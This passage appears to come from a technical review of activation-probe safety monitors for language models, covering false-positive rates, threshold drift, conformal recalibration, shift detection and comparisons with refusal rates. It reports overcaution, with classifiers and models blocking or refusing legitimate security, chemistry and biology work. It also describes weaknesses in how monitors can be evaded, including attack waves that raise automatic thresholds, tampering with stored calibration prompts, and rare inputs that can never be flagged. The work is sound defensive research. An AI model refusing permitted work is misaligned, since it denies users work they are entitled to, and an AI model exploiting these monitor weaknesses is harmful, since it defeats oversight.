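A small group of users can have a much higher FPR than the average. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.71% of short hard negatives. If 1% of benign requests were hard negatives, the overall FPR would be 0.76%, and that 1% would account for about 9% of the false alarms. Someone who sent 50 hard negatives a day could expect three or four false alarms daily, compared with one every three days for someone who sent 50 ordinary requests a day.

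Cybersecurity experts supplied and labelled the hard negatives in that test. They include questions about how a past breach worked, requests to check code for weaknesses, and questions from students on security training platforms. Kramár and colleagues consider it acceptable to flag such requests occasionally, so they gave these requests a weight of 2, compared with 50 for ordinary prompts. Those weights treat each false alarm equally only if ordinary prompts are 25 times as common as hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem when used as a classifier, flagging 14.09% of the short hard negatives and 0.3% of ordinary prompts.

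False positives also affect scientists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's original text classifiers flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe in the later system flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, but they give no figure.

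Evidence from live services is thinner. Anthropic tells users that its safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation, and it offers security professionals a verification programme with fewer blocks. It warns that even approved users may be blocked on permitted work. These notices confirm that the problem exists, but they include no rates or information on whether the classifiers are probes. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* relays accounts of harmless requests that the model's safeguards blocked, but we cannot tell from complaints how common such blocks are.

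An FPR can also leave out part of the burden on benign users. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, had language models assess stand-ins for dangerous and harmless biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the 100 harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18. The study's FPRs exclude these refusals because they cover only the sequences that a model assessed.

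### What developers have not published

Neither Google nor Anthropic has published a false-positive rate measured on labelled live traffic. Kramár and colleagues report error rates only from test sets. To turn Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate into a false-positive rate, someone would have to read a sample of the refused queries and multiply the refusal rate by the share refused by mistake. Anthropic would also need to estimate the prevalence of harmful queries to tell how many the system let through.

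The two papers also don't report false-positive rates in live traffic by user, occupation, language or type of customer, so the burden on a security analyst or a chemist is unknown. Outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, attacked versions of Anthropic's system to look for weaknesses, but such tests measure missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues mention no comparable outside check of false alarms.

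## Re-setting and checking a threshold in use

An operator whose threshold has drifted can choose from four main repairs. These require different data, and only some of them help when the probe no longer ranks harmful inputs above benign ones.

| Repair | What it needs | Threshold failure | Ranking failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New quantile on recent benign inputs | A sample of current inputs that someone has checked | Fixes it | Restores the FPR but not detection |
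| New quantile on unlabelled traffic | Traffic in which harmful inputs are rare | Fixes it approximately | Restores the FPR but not detection |
| Separate thresholds by input type | Benign inputs of every type, and a reliable way to tell the types apart | Fixes it within each type | Fixes only the part that comes from differences between types |
| Retraining on harder benign examples | Labelled harmful and benign inputs, then a new threshold | Fixes it through the new threshold | Can fix it if the activations contain the distinction |

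### A new quantile on recent benign inputs

The simplest repair is to keep the probe's weights and re-set the threshold by the original procedure, using benign inputs from current traffic. This needs no harmful examples and works whether the scores have moved up or down. It can reduce detection, however. When Tehabsim and colleagues re-set probe thresholds on real users' prompts, the probes lost 20 to 36 points of TPR.

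A reviewer has to confirm that the new inputs are benign, but needs to read only the highest-scoring ones because the threshold depends on the top few benign scores. The reviewer can start at the highest score and stop after finding enough benign inputs. If 1,000 requests have the score distributions of the running example and ten are harmful, a reviewer looking for the ten highest benign scores will read about 15 requests, about five of them harmful. If 50 are harmful, the reviewer will read about 35. Each harmful request that the reviewer wrongly passes as benign pushes the threshold up.

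*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applies this repair to probes after fine-tuning the underlying model, setting the new threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on 100 benign prompts. With so few scores, the threshold's true FPR has a 95% range of roughly 2% to 11%, even if the prompts match the traffic perfectly. The probes had also trained on these prompts before the fine-tuning, so the paper adds a second test with separate prompts for training, calibration and evaluation.

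### A quantile on unlabelled traffic

Operators usually have far more traffic than anyone has labelled. If they treat all of it as benign, harmful inputs fill places at the top of the sorted list and push the threshold up. Suppose a pool of 1,000 requests contains 50 harmful ones, and the operator picks the threshold that leaves ten requests above it. In the running example, about nine of those ten are harmful, and the threshold is 3.22 instead of 2.33.

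| Harmful share of the pool | Threshold that flags 1% of the pool | Realised FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2.34 | 0.95% | 49% |
| 1% | 2.52 | 0.58% | 42% |
| 5% | 3.22 | 0.065% | 19% |
| 25% | 4.08 | 0.002% | 4% |

The error hardly matters in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, but it becomes serious during a wave of attacks, when an automatically updated threshold would rise and let most of them through.

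Shire and Kim tested a more careful version on probes whose underlying model had changed. They chose a new threshold that flagged the same share of traffic after the change as the old threshold had flagged before it. The effect of harmful inputs on the threshold cancels out as long as their share stays the same. With 1% harmful inputs before and after, the FPR was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the share rose from 1% to 5%, the FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the probes caught 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. At a 25% share, they caught 4% to 7%. The running example gives nearly the same figures for this method (a TPR of 27% at a 5% share and 6% at 25%), so the harmful inputs in the pool are enough to explain the drop in TPR.

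### Separate thresholds by input type

A single threshold can stay within its false-positive limit on average but far exceed it on one type of input. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) reports an example from a text classifier that reads file paths. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 3% of harmless Windows paths and 24% of harmless Linux paths. At 0.85, it flagged 0.5% and 2%. An operator could therefore use 0.5 for Windows and 0.85 for Linux to get similar false-positive rates. These rates come from harmless files, so they don't measure how much detection would fall on Linux at the higher threshold.

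Inputs to activation probes can naturally be grouped by language, length, format and topic. Topic matters most for the legitimate requests on harmful topics that Schwarz tested, because his probes ranked requests better within a topic than across topics. Setting a separate threshold for each topic could recover some of that difference, though Schwarz did not try it.

Each type needs its own calibration set, so a guaranteed 1% false-positive budget requires 299 benign inputs per type. The operator also has to identify the type reliably. If users can choose it, for instance by saying they work in security, attackers will choose the type with the most lenient threshold.

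### Retraining, and keeping the scale steady afterwards

When harmful and benign scores overlap, the probe needs new weights. Schwarz's classifiers trained on matched pairs, described earlier, are the best evidence that training on harder benign examples can produce the weights it needs. Requests that the probe flagged and a reviewer cleared are a convenient source of these examples, since they are benign and score high. Each should go into either the training data or the calibration set, but not both.

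Retraining also changes what a raw score means, so every threshold that a customer or another system has stored becomes wrong. Berlin, a method from the vendor Cisco, avoids this problem by rescaling the scores. For each new detector, it sorts the scores of benign inputs and fits a decreasing curve that maps raw score to FPR. It then converts the FPR to a fixed scale, on which 0.1 stands for 10%, 0.3 for 1%, 0.5 for 0.1%, 0.7 for 0.01% and 0.85 for 0.001%. A customer can log requests at 0.1, raise an alert at 0.3 and block at 0.5, and keep those settings when the detector changes.

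Raw scores are hard to work with. In the card-fraud data that Berlin used, the raw thresholds for false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% were 0.0036, 0.0207 and 0.9993. The detector caught 83% of fraud at the 0.1% rate, but Berlin points out that a detector that caught almost none at that rate would fit the same scale. The published test covers one fraud detector on one split of the data, so it does not test whether rates hold from one release to the next. The method also does not handle a change in users. Cisco states that the method's accuracy depends on benign traffic staying fairly constant, and that operators still need fresh benign data and drift monitoring.

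### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction gives detectors a threshold rule very close to the plain quantile. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs, sorts the *n* benign calibration scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the false-positive budget. It flags any new input that scores strictly above the threshold. With 200 scores and a 5% budget, the position is 191, one place higher than the plain quantile.

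If a new benign input comes from the same distribution as the 200 calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when all the scores are ranked together. The system flags the input if its score is in the top ten places, so the probability of a false positive is 10/201, or just under 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, as long as the calibration inputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

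The conformal rule limits the average FPR to 5% over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A threshold set from one sample of 200 benign inputs still has about a 45% chance of a true FPR above 5%. The binomial rule of Tong and colleagues limits that chance to 5% by setting a stricter threshold. For a 5% FPR limit, it needs at least 59 benign inputs, while the conformal rule needs 19.

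Both guarantees fail when the new inputs differ from the calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example with two types of input, one of which tends to score much lower. If that type is more common in the calibration set than in later traffic, the quantile is too low. Suppose 90% of the calibration inputs are ordinary requests and 10% are security questions, which score one standard deviation higher. The threshold for a 1% FPR on this mixture is 2.59 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary requests. If security questions later make up half of benign traffic, the same threshold flags 3.1% of it.

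### Weighting the calibration set

The calibration set in that example contains the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions, and weighting its scores can correct this. Each score's weight is its input's density ratio, which is how common such an input is in the new traffic divided by how common it is in the calibration set. Here the weight is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for an ordinary request and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a security question. The weighted 1% threshold is 3.08, which meets the budget on the new traffic.

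Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that the conformal guarantee still holds if the weights are exactly right. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits, the intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting with the true density ratios raised the shifted figure to 90.8%.

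The method requires a calibration set that contains every kind of benign input in the new traffic, because weighting cannot account for kinds that are missing. It also requires the relation between an input and its label to stay the same. The operator must estimate the ratios, usually from unlabelled traffic, and a wave of attacks in that traffic can distort the estimates.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative, because a few inputs carry much of the weight. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 calibration inputs in the example above, it is 360. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) analyses how far a single weighted threshold can deviate from the average guarantee. In one of its examples, the ratio is 21 in one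 region and about 0.99 elsewhere, so any bound that scales with the largest ratio effectively shrinks the calibration set by a factor of 21.

The exact method creates a further problem for a safety monitor because it also gives the new input its own weight, placed at an infinitely high score. If that weight is more than 1% of the total, the threshold for a 1% FPR is infinite, and the system cannot flag the input. With 1,000 calibration inputs as above, this happens to any request whose ratio exceeds about 10, so a strange request of a kind that rarely appears in the calibration set would always pass.

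### How estimated weights collapse

Density ratios are hard to estimate when each input has thousands of coordinates. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried to estimate them for four classifiers of harmful text. None is an activation probe in the sense used here, but the vectors that Leong weighted are the size of a probe's inputs. They have 768 coordinates for two small classifiers, 4,096 for Meta's language model Llama Guard 3, and 3,584 for Google's language model ShieldGemma.

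The usual way to estimate the ratios is to train a second classifier, here a logistic regression, to tell calibration inputs from new ones. Inputs that it scores as more likely to be new get higher weights. Leong had 300 calibration inputs and 200 new ones, fewer than the number of coordinates. For three of the four classifiers, the logistic regression separated the two groups perfectly and gave every calibration input a ratio near zero. Leong's code replaced any ratio below 0.1 with 0.1, so all 300 inputs got the same weight and the weighted threshold was nearly identical to the unweighted one.

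Nothing in the output shows this failure. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally be a good sign. The collapse occurred on all three kinds of shift that Leong tried. It also partly occurred in a control on one of the small classifiers, where both groups came from the same source but 30% of the weights were still at the lower limit. So having too many coordinates for the number of inputs can produce much of the effect without any shift.

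Reducing the vectors to their 32 main directions of variation before estimating the ratios helped on one shift, where the new inputs were real jailbreaks. The share of cases in which the system's set of plausible labels contained the true one rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 64 directions ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128 both did. These recoveries are weak evidence that weighting can repair a false-positive rate, because all of Leong's calibration inputs were benign and all the new ones harmful. The labels therefore changed along with the inputs, and the experiment did not measure a false-positive rate.

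A probe's operator can avoid most of this difficulty by weighting on a few coarse features, such as the topic and length of a request, but may miss changes within each category.

### When the model changes and the prompts do not

An update to the language model also changes a probe's scores, but in this case the operator can run the same prompts through the old and new versions. Shire and Kim trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts each, set a threshold for a 1% FPR, and then applied both unchanged to the updated model. They tested 18 cases from 16 updates of public models with up to nine billion parameters.

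The FPR at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases, most of which turned a base model into a chat model. The other nine cases were updates to models, most of which had already had chat training. Among these, the FPR at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

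The worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The TPR also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. At a deeper layer, the probe flagged 48% of XSTest's harmless prompts after the same update, up from 5%. Loosening the false-positive budget to 5% helped only somewhat, as the rate still at least doubled in five cases and fell by more than half in one.

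Since the ranking was nearly intact, moving the threshold was enough to restore the FPR. Shire and Kim passed 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model in the first group and used the scores to set a new threshold for a 1% FPR. In all nine cases, the average FPR on other prompts was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target. The TPR stayed close to or above its pre-update level, except for the Mistral probes, where it fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the other.

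The stored prompts must come from the population for which the operator set the threshold. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent anonymous submission in which benign inputs from another population left the false-positive rate off target. Operators must also protect the stored prompts from tampering, because anyone who can alter them can move the threshold.

Repairs that leave the threshold alone did worse. One of them recomputes the average and spread used to standardise each coordinate, using prompts run through the new model. The FPR was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target when those were the probe's own training prompts, half of them harmful, and 5 to 24 times its target when they were live traffic that was 1% harmful. The probe had learned its weights relative to an average midway between harmful and benign prompts, but nearly all of the live prompts were benign. In the running example, centring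 on benign prompts alone raises every score by 1.16, which increases the FPR from 1% to 12%.

Another repair maps the new activations back to the old ones with a linear transformation. One version left the FPR more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in every case, and a stricter version, limited to rotations and reflections, did so in 13 of 27 cases. The operator would have to re-measure the FPR after using either version.

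### Estimating the new rate without labels

Shire and Kim's two-moment model, which shifts and stretches the old benign scores, was less accurate in the 22 cases where the FPR had clearly changed. Its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 17 of those cases, compared with nine when the model could change only the average score.

The same idea yields a check that an operator can run before trusting an old threshold on a new model. Score the stored benign prompts with both versions, and let μ₀ and σ₀ be the average and spread of the old scores and μ₁ and σ₁ those of the new ones. If the scores were normally distributed, the FPR at threshold *T* would change by the factor

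(1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁)) / (1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀))

with Φ as in the AUROC formula. In the running example, suppose the average rises by 0.5 and the spread by a fifth. The old threshold of 2.33 is then 1.53 new standard deviations above the average, and the estimated FPR is 6.4%, about six times the target. The check raises an alarm if the factor is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim compared this with other checks on 156 test cases, one for each layer they examined in the first group of updates. About 103 were damaged, meaning the true FPR had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

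| Check | What it compares | Damaged cases missed | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | Ranking of labelled prompts before and after | 98% | 0% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Whole distribution of benign scores | 3% | 46% |
| Estimated FPR | Normal tails above the threshold | 8% | 10% |
| Recount | Stored benign prompts above the threshold | 6% | 11% |

The AUROC rule, adapted from a published benchmark, raises an alarm if the AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the rule missed nearly all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the next part explains, responds to any change in the scores. It caught almost all of the damage but also gave a needless alarm in nearly half of the undamaged cases.

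Estimating the FPR and recounting it performed about equally well. A recount relies on the roughly ten scores out of 1,000 that exceed the threshold, so chance alone can make the FPR look halved or doubled. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but assumes normal tails. An operator can run both on the same scores.

None of the three checks on benign prompts can show whether the probe has begun to miss more harmful prompts. Shire and Kim therefore also held back 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts in each of three categories of harm. In their strongest tests, on models altered to hide one category from the probe, testing the probe on these prompts revealed all eight cases in which detection of that category fell by at least ten points. They designed this check after seeing the results it was meant to catch, and it has not yet been tested on new ones.

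### Watching live traffic for a change

If the model stays the same, stored prompts score exactly as they did before, so none of the checks in the table can detect a change in users. To detect one, the operator has to compare scores from live traffic with a reference.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of scores by computing the share of each sample that lies below every possible score and taking the largest gap between the two shares. Leong compared a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference of the same size, and set the alarm level using 50 simulated streams with no shift. Each test stream held 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from a shifted source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks or text in Singlish.

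Leong counted 694 valid detections across 800 streams (86.8%), meaning that the alarm came after the change and a paired stream without a change triggered none. Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, so all 106 failures were alarms before the change or on the paired stream. With the window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 inputs, varying from about 24 to 94 across combinations of classifier and shift. The false-alarm rate on the streams without a change ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier.

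These results come from an easy case, in which the stream switched at once from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with a partial change, the test detected 80% of the changes only when at least 20% of inputs came from the shifted source. CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 inputs to respond. Its false-alarm rate on mixed benign traffic remains unclear, because it alarmed on every stream in one of Leong's runs, while in another the rate hardly changed.

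Mixed traffic also raised the false-alarm rate of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. When Leong built a benign stream from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Setting the alarm level on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. One classifier scored 62% of creative prompts as unsafe, so such prompts are also a good candidate for a separate threshold.

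A shift test and a false-positive rate (FPR) depend on different parts of the score distribution. If 3% of benign inputs move from just below the threshold to just above it, the FPR rises from 1% to 4%, but the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is only 0.03. With two samples of 100, chance produces a gap above 0.19 about 5% of the time, and detecting a gap of 0.03 takes more than 4,000 scores in each sample. A large change among low scores triggers the test without changing the FPR.

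The most direct check is still to read a random sample of the inputs the probe flags. Anthropic's refusal rate does not include this step. If the probe flags 3.4% of traffic and 197 of 200 sampled flags are benign, the false-positive rate is about 3.3%, provided harmful inputs are rare.

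## Why an AUROC cannot be compared with a refusal rate

Before accepting a probe's false alarms and repairs, an operator needs to know whether the probe catches more than the model already refuses. Comparing the probe's AUROC with the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses can make the probe look better than it is. Suppose that a model refuses 70% of harmful requests and 2% of benign ones. The probe in the running example has an AUROC of 0.95, but when its threshold is set so that it also flags 2% of benign requests, it catches only 61% of the harmful ones.

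The 70% is a true-positive rate (TPR) at one false-positive rate (FPR). The 0.95 is the probe's average TPR over all FPRs, including unusable ones. Half of the weight in that average falls on FPRs above 50%, where the probe catches over 99% of harmful requests.

A refusal rate on harmful prompts also means little without the rate on benign prompts, because a model that refuses every request scores 100%. Many evaluations leave out the benign rate. For this reason, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues that tests using encoded requests should include benign prompts.

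### A point and a curve

On a plot of TPR against FPR, the model's refusals are a single point, at 2% FPR and 70% TPR, while the probe is an ROC curve. At 2% FPR, the probe's TPR is 61%, nine percentage points below the model's. The probe reaches 70% TPR only at an FPR of 3.6%.

If an evaluation omits the refusal rate on benign prompts, readers know the vertical position of the model's point on the ROC plot but not its horizontal position. In this example, the refusals beat the probe if the model refuses fewer than 3.6% of benign requests, and above that rate the probe does better. The 70% refusal rate and the 0.95 AUROC are not enough to determine which is the case.

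Even if the refusals' FPR is known, the AUROC does not determine the TPR at that FPR. If the TPR is *t* at an FPR of 2%, the curve is at least *t* high from there on, so the area under it is at least 0.98*t*. An area of 0.95 therefore limits *t* to 97%, but it sets no lower limit, because a curve can stay at zero up to 2% and rise steeply afterwards. In the running example, the stretch below 2% contributes less than 0.01 to the area, so a probe that caught nothing there could still have an AUROC of 0.94.

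Less extreme differences in shape can also change which detector is better. The three probes below have normally distributed scores and differ only in the spread of the harmful scores and the distance between the benign and harmful averages, both measured in benign standard deviations.

| Spread of harmful scores | Distance between averages | AUROC | TPR at a 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.95 | 33% |
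| 1 | 2.33 | 0.95 | 61% |
| 2 | 3.68 | 0.95 | 79% |

Only the probe with the widest harmful scores beats the model's 70%.

Real detectors with similar AUROCs can also perform differently at a given FPR. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of safeguards for agents that use tools, three language-model judges had AUROCs near 0.81 but visibly different ROC curves at low FPRs. Mishra and colleagues tested two probes, a classifier built on sentence embeddings, and Llama Guard 3 on reworded prompts. All four had a median AUROC of about 0.81, but at the FPR of the models' own refusals, they caught between 31.5% and 39.5% of harmful prompts.

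A model with a lower AUROC can even perform better at a required detection rate. *TRUST* (2026) is about software that dismisses low-risk mammograms so that radiologists need not read them. On one of its datasets, the model with the lowest AUROC of five dismissed the most cases at both required cancer-detection rates.

### Giving the refusals an AUROC

One way to put both detectors on the same scale would be to compute an AUROC for the refusals. Give each refused request a score of 1 and each answered request a score of 0, then draw one harmful and one benign request at random. The harmful one scores higher if the model refuses it and answers the benign one, which has probability TPR · (1 − FPR). The two tie if the model refuses both or answers both, and a tie counts as one half. Adding these up gives

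AUROC of a yes/no decision = (1 + TPR − FPR)/2

For the model in the example, this is (1 + 0.70 − 0.02)/2 = 0.84. On the chart, it is the area under the two straight lines that join the model's point to the bottom left and top right corners. It also equals one minus the balanced error.

Comparing the model's 0.84 with the probe's 0.95 unfairly favours the probe, which catches fewer harmful requests at a 2% FPR. The probe's figure is calculated from its whole range of scores, while the model's is calculated from refusals, which provide only one operating point. Reducing the probe's scores to a yes/no decision at a 2% FPR would lower its figure from 0.95 to 0.79, below the model's 0.84.

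The formula's result also doesn't show the FPR, which matters to users. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones gets 0.84, the same as the model in the example, but refuses fifteen times as many benign requests.

Another approach is to assume that refusals come from a hidden graded score, normally distributed with the same standard deviation for positives and negatives. An FPR of 2% and a TPR of 70% then imply means 2.58 standard deviations apart and an AUROC of 0.97. This is above the probe's 0.95, which agrees with the comparison at 2% FPR. But the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the ROC curve, which can't be tested with a single point.

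### Catching more by flagging more

The opposite error compares the model's refusals with the probe at a looser threshold. At its default threshold, midway between the averages, the probe in the running example catches 88% of harmful requests with an FPR of 12%, while the model refuses 70%. Out of a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, the probe catches about 180 more harmful requests than the model refuses, but it also flags about 102,000 more benign ones.

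Mishra and colleagues point out that any monitor can raise its TPR by flagging more requests. A threshold that flags every request, for example, gives a TPR of 100%. A comparison at the probe's own threshold therefore depends on both how well the probe ranks requests and where its threshold is set.

When one detector has a higher TPR and the other has a lower FPR, choosing between them requires either comparing their TPRs at the same FPR or deciding how much weight to give each kind of error.

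### Fair comparisons with refusals

The simplest fair comparison gives both detectors the same number of false positives. If the model refuses *k* of *n* benign prompts, the probe's threshold is placed between its *k*-th and (*k*+1)-th highest scores on the same *n* prompts. The share of harmful prompts that score above this threshold can then be compared directly with the model's refusal rate on them. Mishra and colleagues use this rule. It requires no assumptions about how serious each kind of error is, how common harmful prompts are or what shape the ROC curve has, and it compares the detectors at an FPR that the model's users already experience.

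Its weakness is that *k* is often small. If a model refuses five of 250 benign prompts, the 95% interval for its FPR runs from about 0.7% to 4.6%. Over that range, the running example's probe has a TPR of 45% to 74%, so the model's 70% could be better or worse than the probe's. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the typical model refused about 24 of 536 benign prompts. To include this uncertainty in their intervals, they resampled the harmful and benign prompts 1,000 times and set a new threshold each time. If the model refuses no benign prompts, the threshold depends only on the highest benign score, and the comparison needs a larger or harder benign set.

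The choice of benign prompts can also determine whether a probe outperforms refusals. In Mishra and colleagues' study, one linear probe trailed the refusals by 8 points when the FPR was set on harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, but led by 47 points when it was set on harmless requests containing alarming words.

The match can fix the TPR instead. To catch 70% of harmful requests, the probe in the example needs an FPR of 3.6%, so it raises about 80% more false alarms than the model's refusals do. This version suits an operator who has promised a certain detection rate, but the result depends on which harmful prompts are in the test.

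#### Expected cost

Comparing the probe with refusals only at the refusals' FPR ignores an advantage of the probe, since its operator can choose another threshold. Expected cost takes this into account. Gao writes the goal as the benefit of detections minus the cost of false alarms and of running the monitor. The table leaves out the running cost and gives the daily cost of errors for a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, in units of the cost of one false alarm.

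| Cost of one miss | Model's refusals | Probe at its cheapest threshold | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 23,000 | 8,800 (FPR 0.08%, TPR 21%) | 10,000 |
| 100 false alarms | 50,000 | 58,800 (FPR 1.6%, TPR 57%) | 100,000 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 320,000 | 245,000 (FPR 12%, TPR 88%) | 1,000,000 |

The refusals do less total harm through misses and false alarms than the probe only if one miss is as bad as between about 50 and 490 false alarms. Outside that range the probe does better, because its threshold can be adjusted while the refusals are fixed. When a miss is only as bad as ten false alarms, the refusals are worse than having no detector.

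These limits depend on the prevalence. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, the refusals would have the lower weighted error when a miss counts as much as about 500 to 4,900 false alarms. Operators rarely know the prevalence or this ratio well, and Gao did not measure the cost of human review or of blocked actions. A comparison by weighted error should therefore state the assumed values and show how far they can change before the result changes. The operator should also choose the probe's threshold with the lowest weighted error on separate data, because choosing it on the test set favors the probe.

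#### A graded refusal score

Scoring refusals on a graded scale gives both detectors an ROC curve. Mishra and colleagues compute such a score from the probability that the model's reply will begin with one of eight typical refusal openers, such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". Before measuring harm detection, they chose the openers by how well the score predicted each model's own refusals. Computing the score doesn't require generating a reply, and the score separates requests the model nearly refused from those it was fully willing to answer.

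With two curves, one can compare the detectors at any FPR and also compare their AUROCs. However, the graded score only estimates what the model does. A reply that opens politely and declines later gets a low score, and one of the eight openers, "I", also begins many helpful replies. The estimate was close in Mishra and colleagues' tests, where the graded score caught 31.4% of harmful prompts at the refusals' FPR and the refusals themselves caught 32.1%.

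### Comparing probes with each other

When every detector has a score, the comparison can focus on the low FPRs at which operators run them. Several measures do this, and they give quite different numbers for the probe in the running example:

| Measure | Value | What it weights |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | Every FPR equally |
| TPR at a 2% FPR | 61% | One FPR |
| Partial AUROC up to a 2% FPR, divided by 0.02 | 47% | FPRs from 0% to 2% equally |
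| Log-scaled AUROC from a 1% FPR | 0.82 | Each tenfold range of FPR equally |
| Log-scaled AUROC from a 0.1% FPR | 0.66 | Each tenfold range of FPR equally |

The TPR at a fixed FPR is the easiest metric to interpret, but it depends on the few benign inputs near the threshold. Partial AUROC averages over a range of thresholds, so it is usually steadier. Partial AUROC can rise while the full AUROC falls, as in Gao's test on refusal prediction.

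The log-scaled AUROC is the area under the curve after plotting the FPR on a logarithmic axis, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so the measure needs a lower limit on the FPR. The last two rows of the table describe the same probe and differ only in that limit. Two log-scaled AUROCs are comparable only if they use the same lower limit.

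*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) uses three of these measures side by side. Its probes check a conversation for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as the model writes its answer. Earlier probes tended to fire on a few technical terms, so the researchers trained theirs to require high scores in several stretches of text.

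The earlier probe had an AUROC of 97.4%, and the new one closed 31.2% of the gap to 100%, a gain of about 0.8 points. The same change raised the TPR at a 1% FPR by 35.55% and the log-scaled AUROC by 16.8%. He and colleagues used the log-scaled AUROC as their main measure because it closely followed the TPR at a 1% FPR. They set the threshold for a 1% FPR on each test set's own benign examples, so the results compare probes at an equal FPR but do not show that a frozen threshold would keep the FPR at 1% on other data.

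The area under the precision-recall curve is another option. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the TPR. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for tool-calling errors, explains that random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC whatever the mix of classes, but on this measure its score is the share of positive cases. A value of 0.3 would therefore be poor on a balanced test set and excellent if one input in a thousand is harmful. The study divides this score by the share of positive cases to make results from different models comparable.

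### What an AUROC shows

An AUROC is a good measure of whether the activations still carry a usable signal on new data, because it does not depend on a threshold.

The AUROC is also stable in small samples. With 100 harmful and 100 benign inputs from the running example, the measured AUROC would usually fall between about 0.92 and 0.98. A threshold set for a 1% FPR on the same 100 benign inputs would be the second-highest benign score. Its true FPR has a 95% range of 0.24% to 5.4%, with a TPR of 31% at the lower limit and 76% at the upper. *Factors Influencing the Statistical Power of Complex Data Analysis Protocols*, a paper on gene-expression data, makes the related point that counting misclassifications detects a real signal less reliably than an AUROC does, because it discards how far each score lies from the threshold.

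An AUROC can also reflect information that the model does not act on. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), linear probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models, but the chat-trained versions had a stronger and more specific internal push towards refusal. A refusal rate cannot distinguish missing information from unused information. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* notes that a model that stops refusing encoded requests may have lost its internal representation of harm, or may have kept it and stopped using it. More safety training data would suit the first case, and a repair to how the model uses the information would suit the second. A probe could help tell the two cases apart, but the researchers withdrew their attempt because their probe did not meet their own standard of evidence.

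The best-known result of this kind is from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The probes detect conversations in which a model's output, such as medical or investment advice, could have serious real-world consequences, whether or not the conversation is harmful. McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, tool use and posts about mental health. Gao later used this benchmark under the name Models Under Pressure.

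Probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916 over the six datasets, and probes on two smaller models reached 0.913 and 0.887. Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to judge the conversations, reached 0.929 but used about a million times as much compute. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary.

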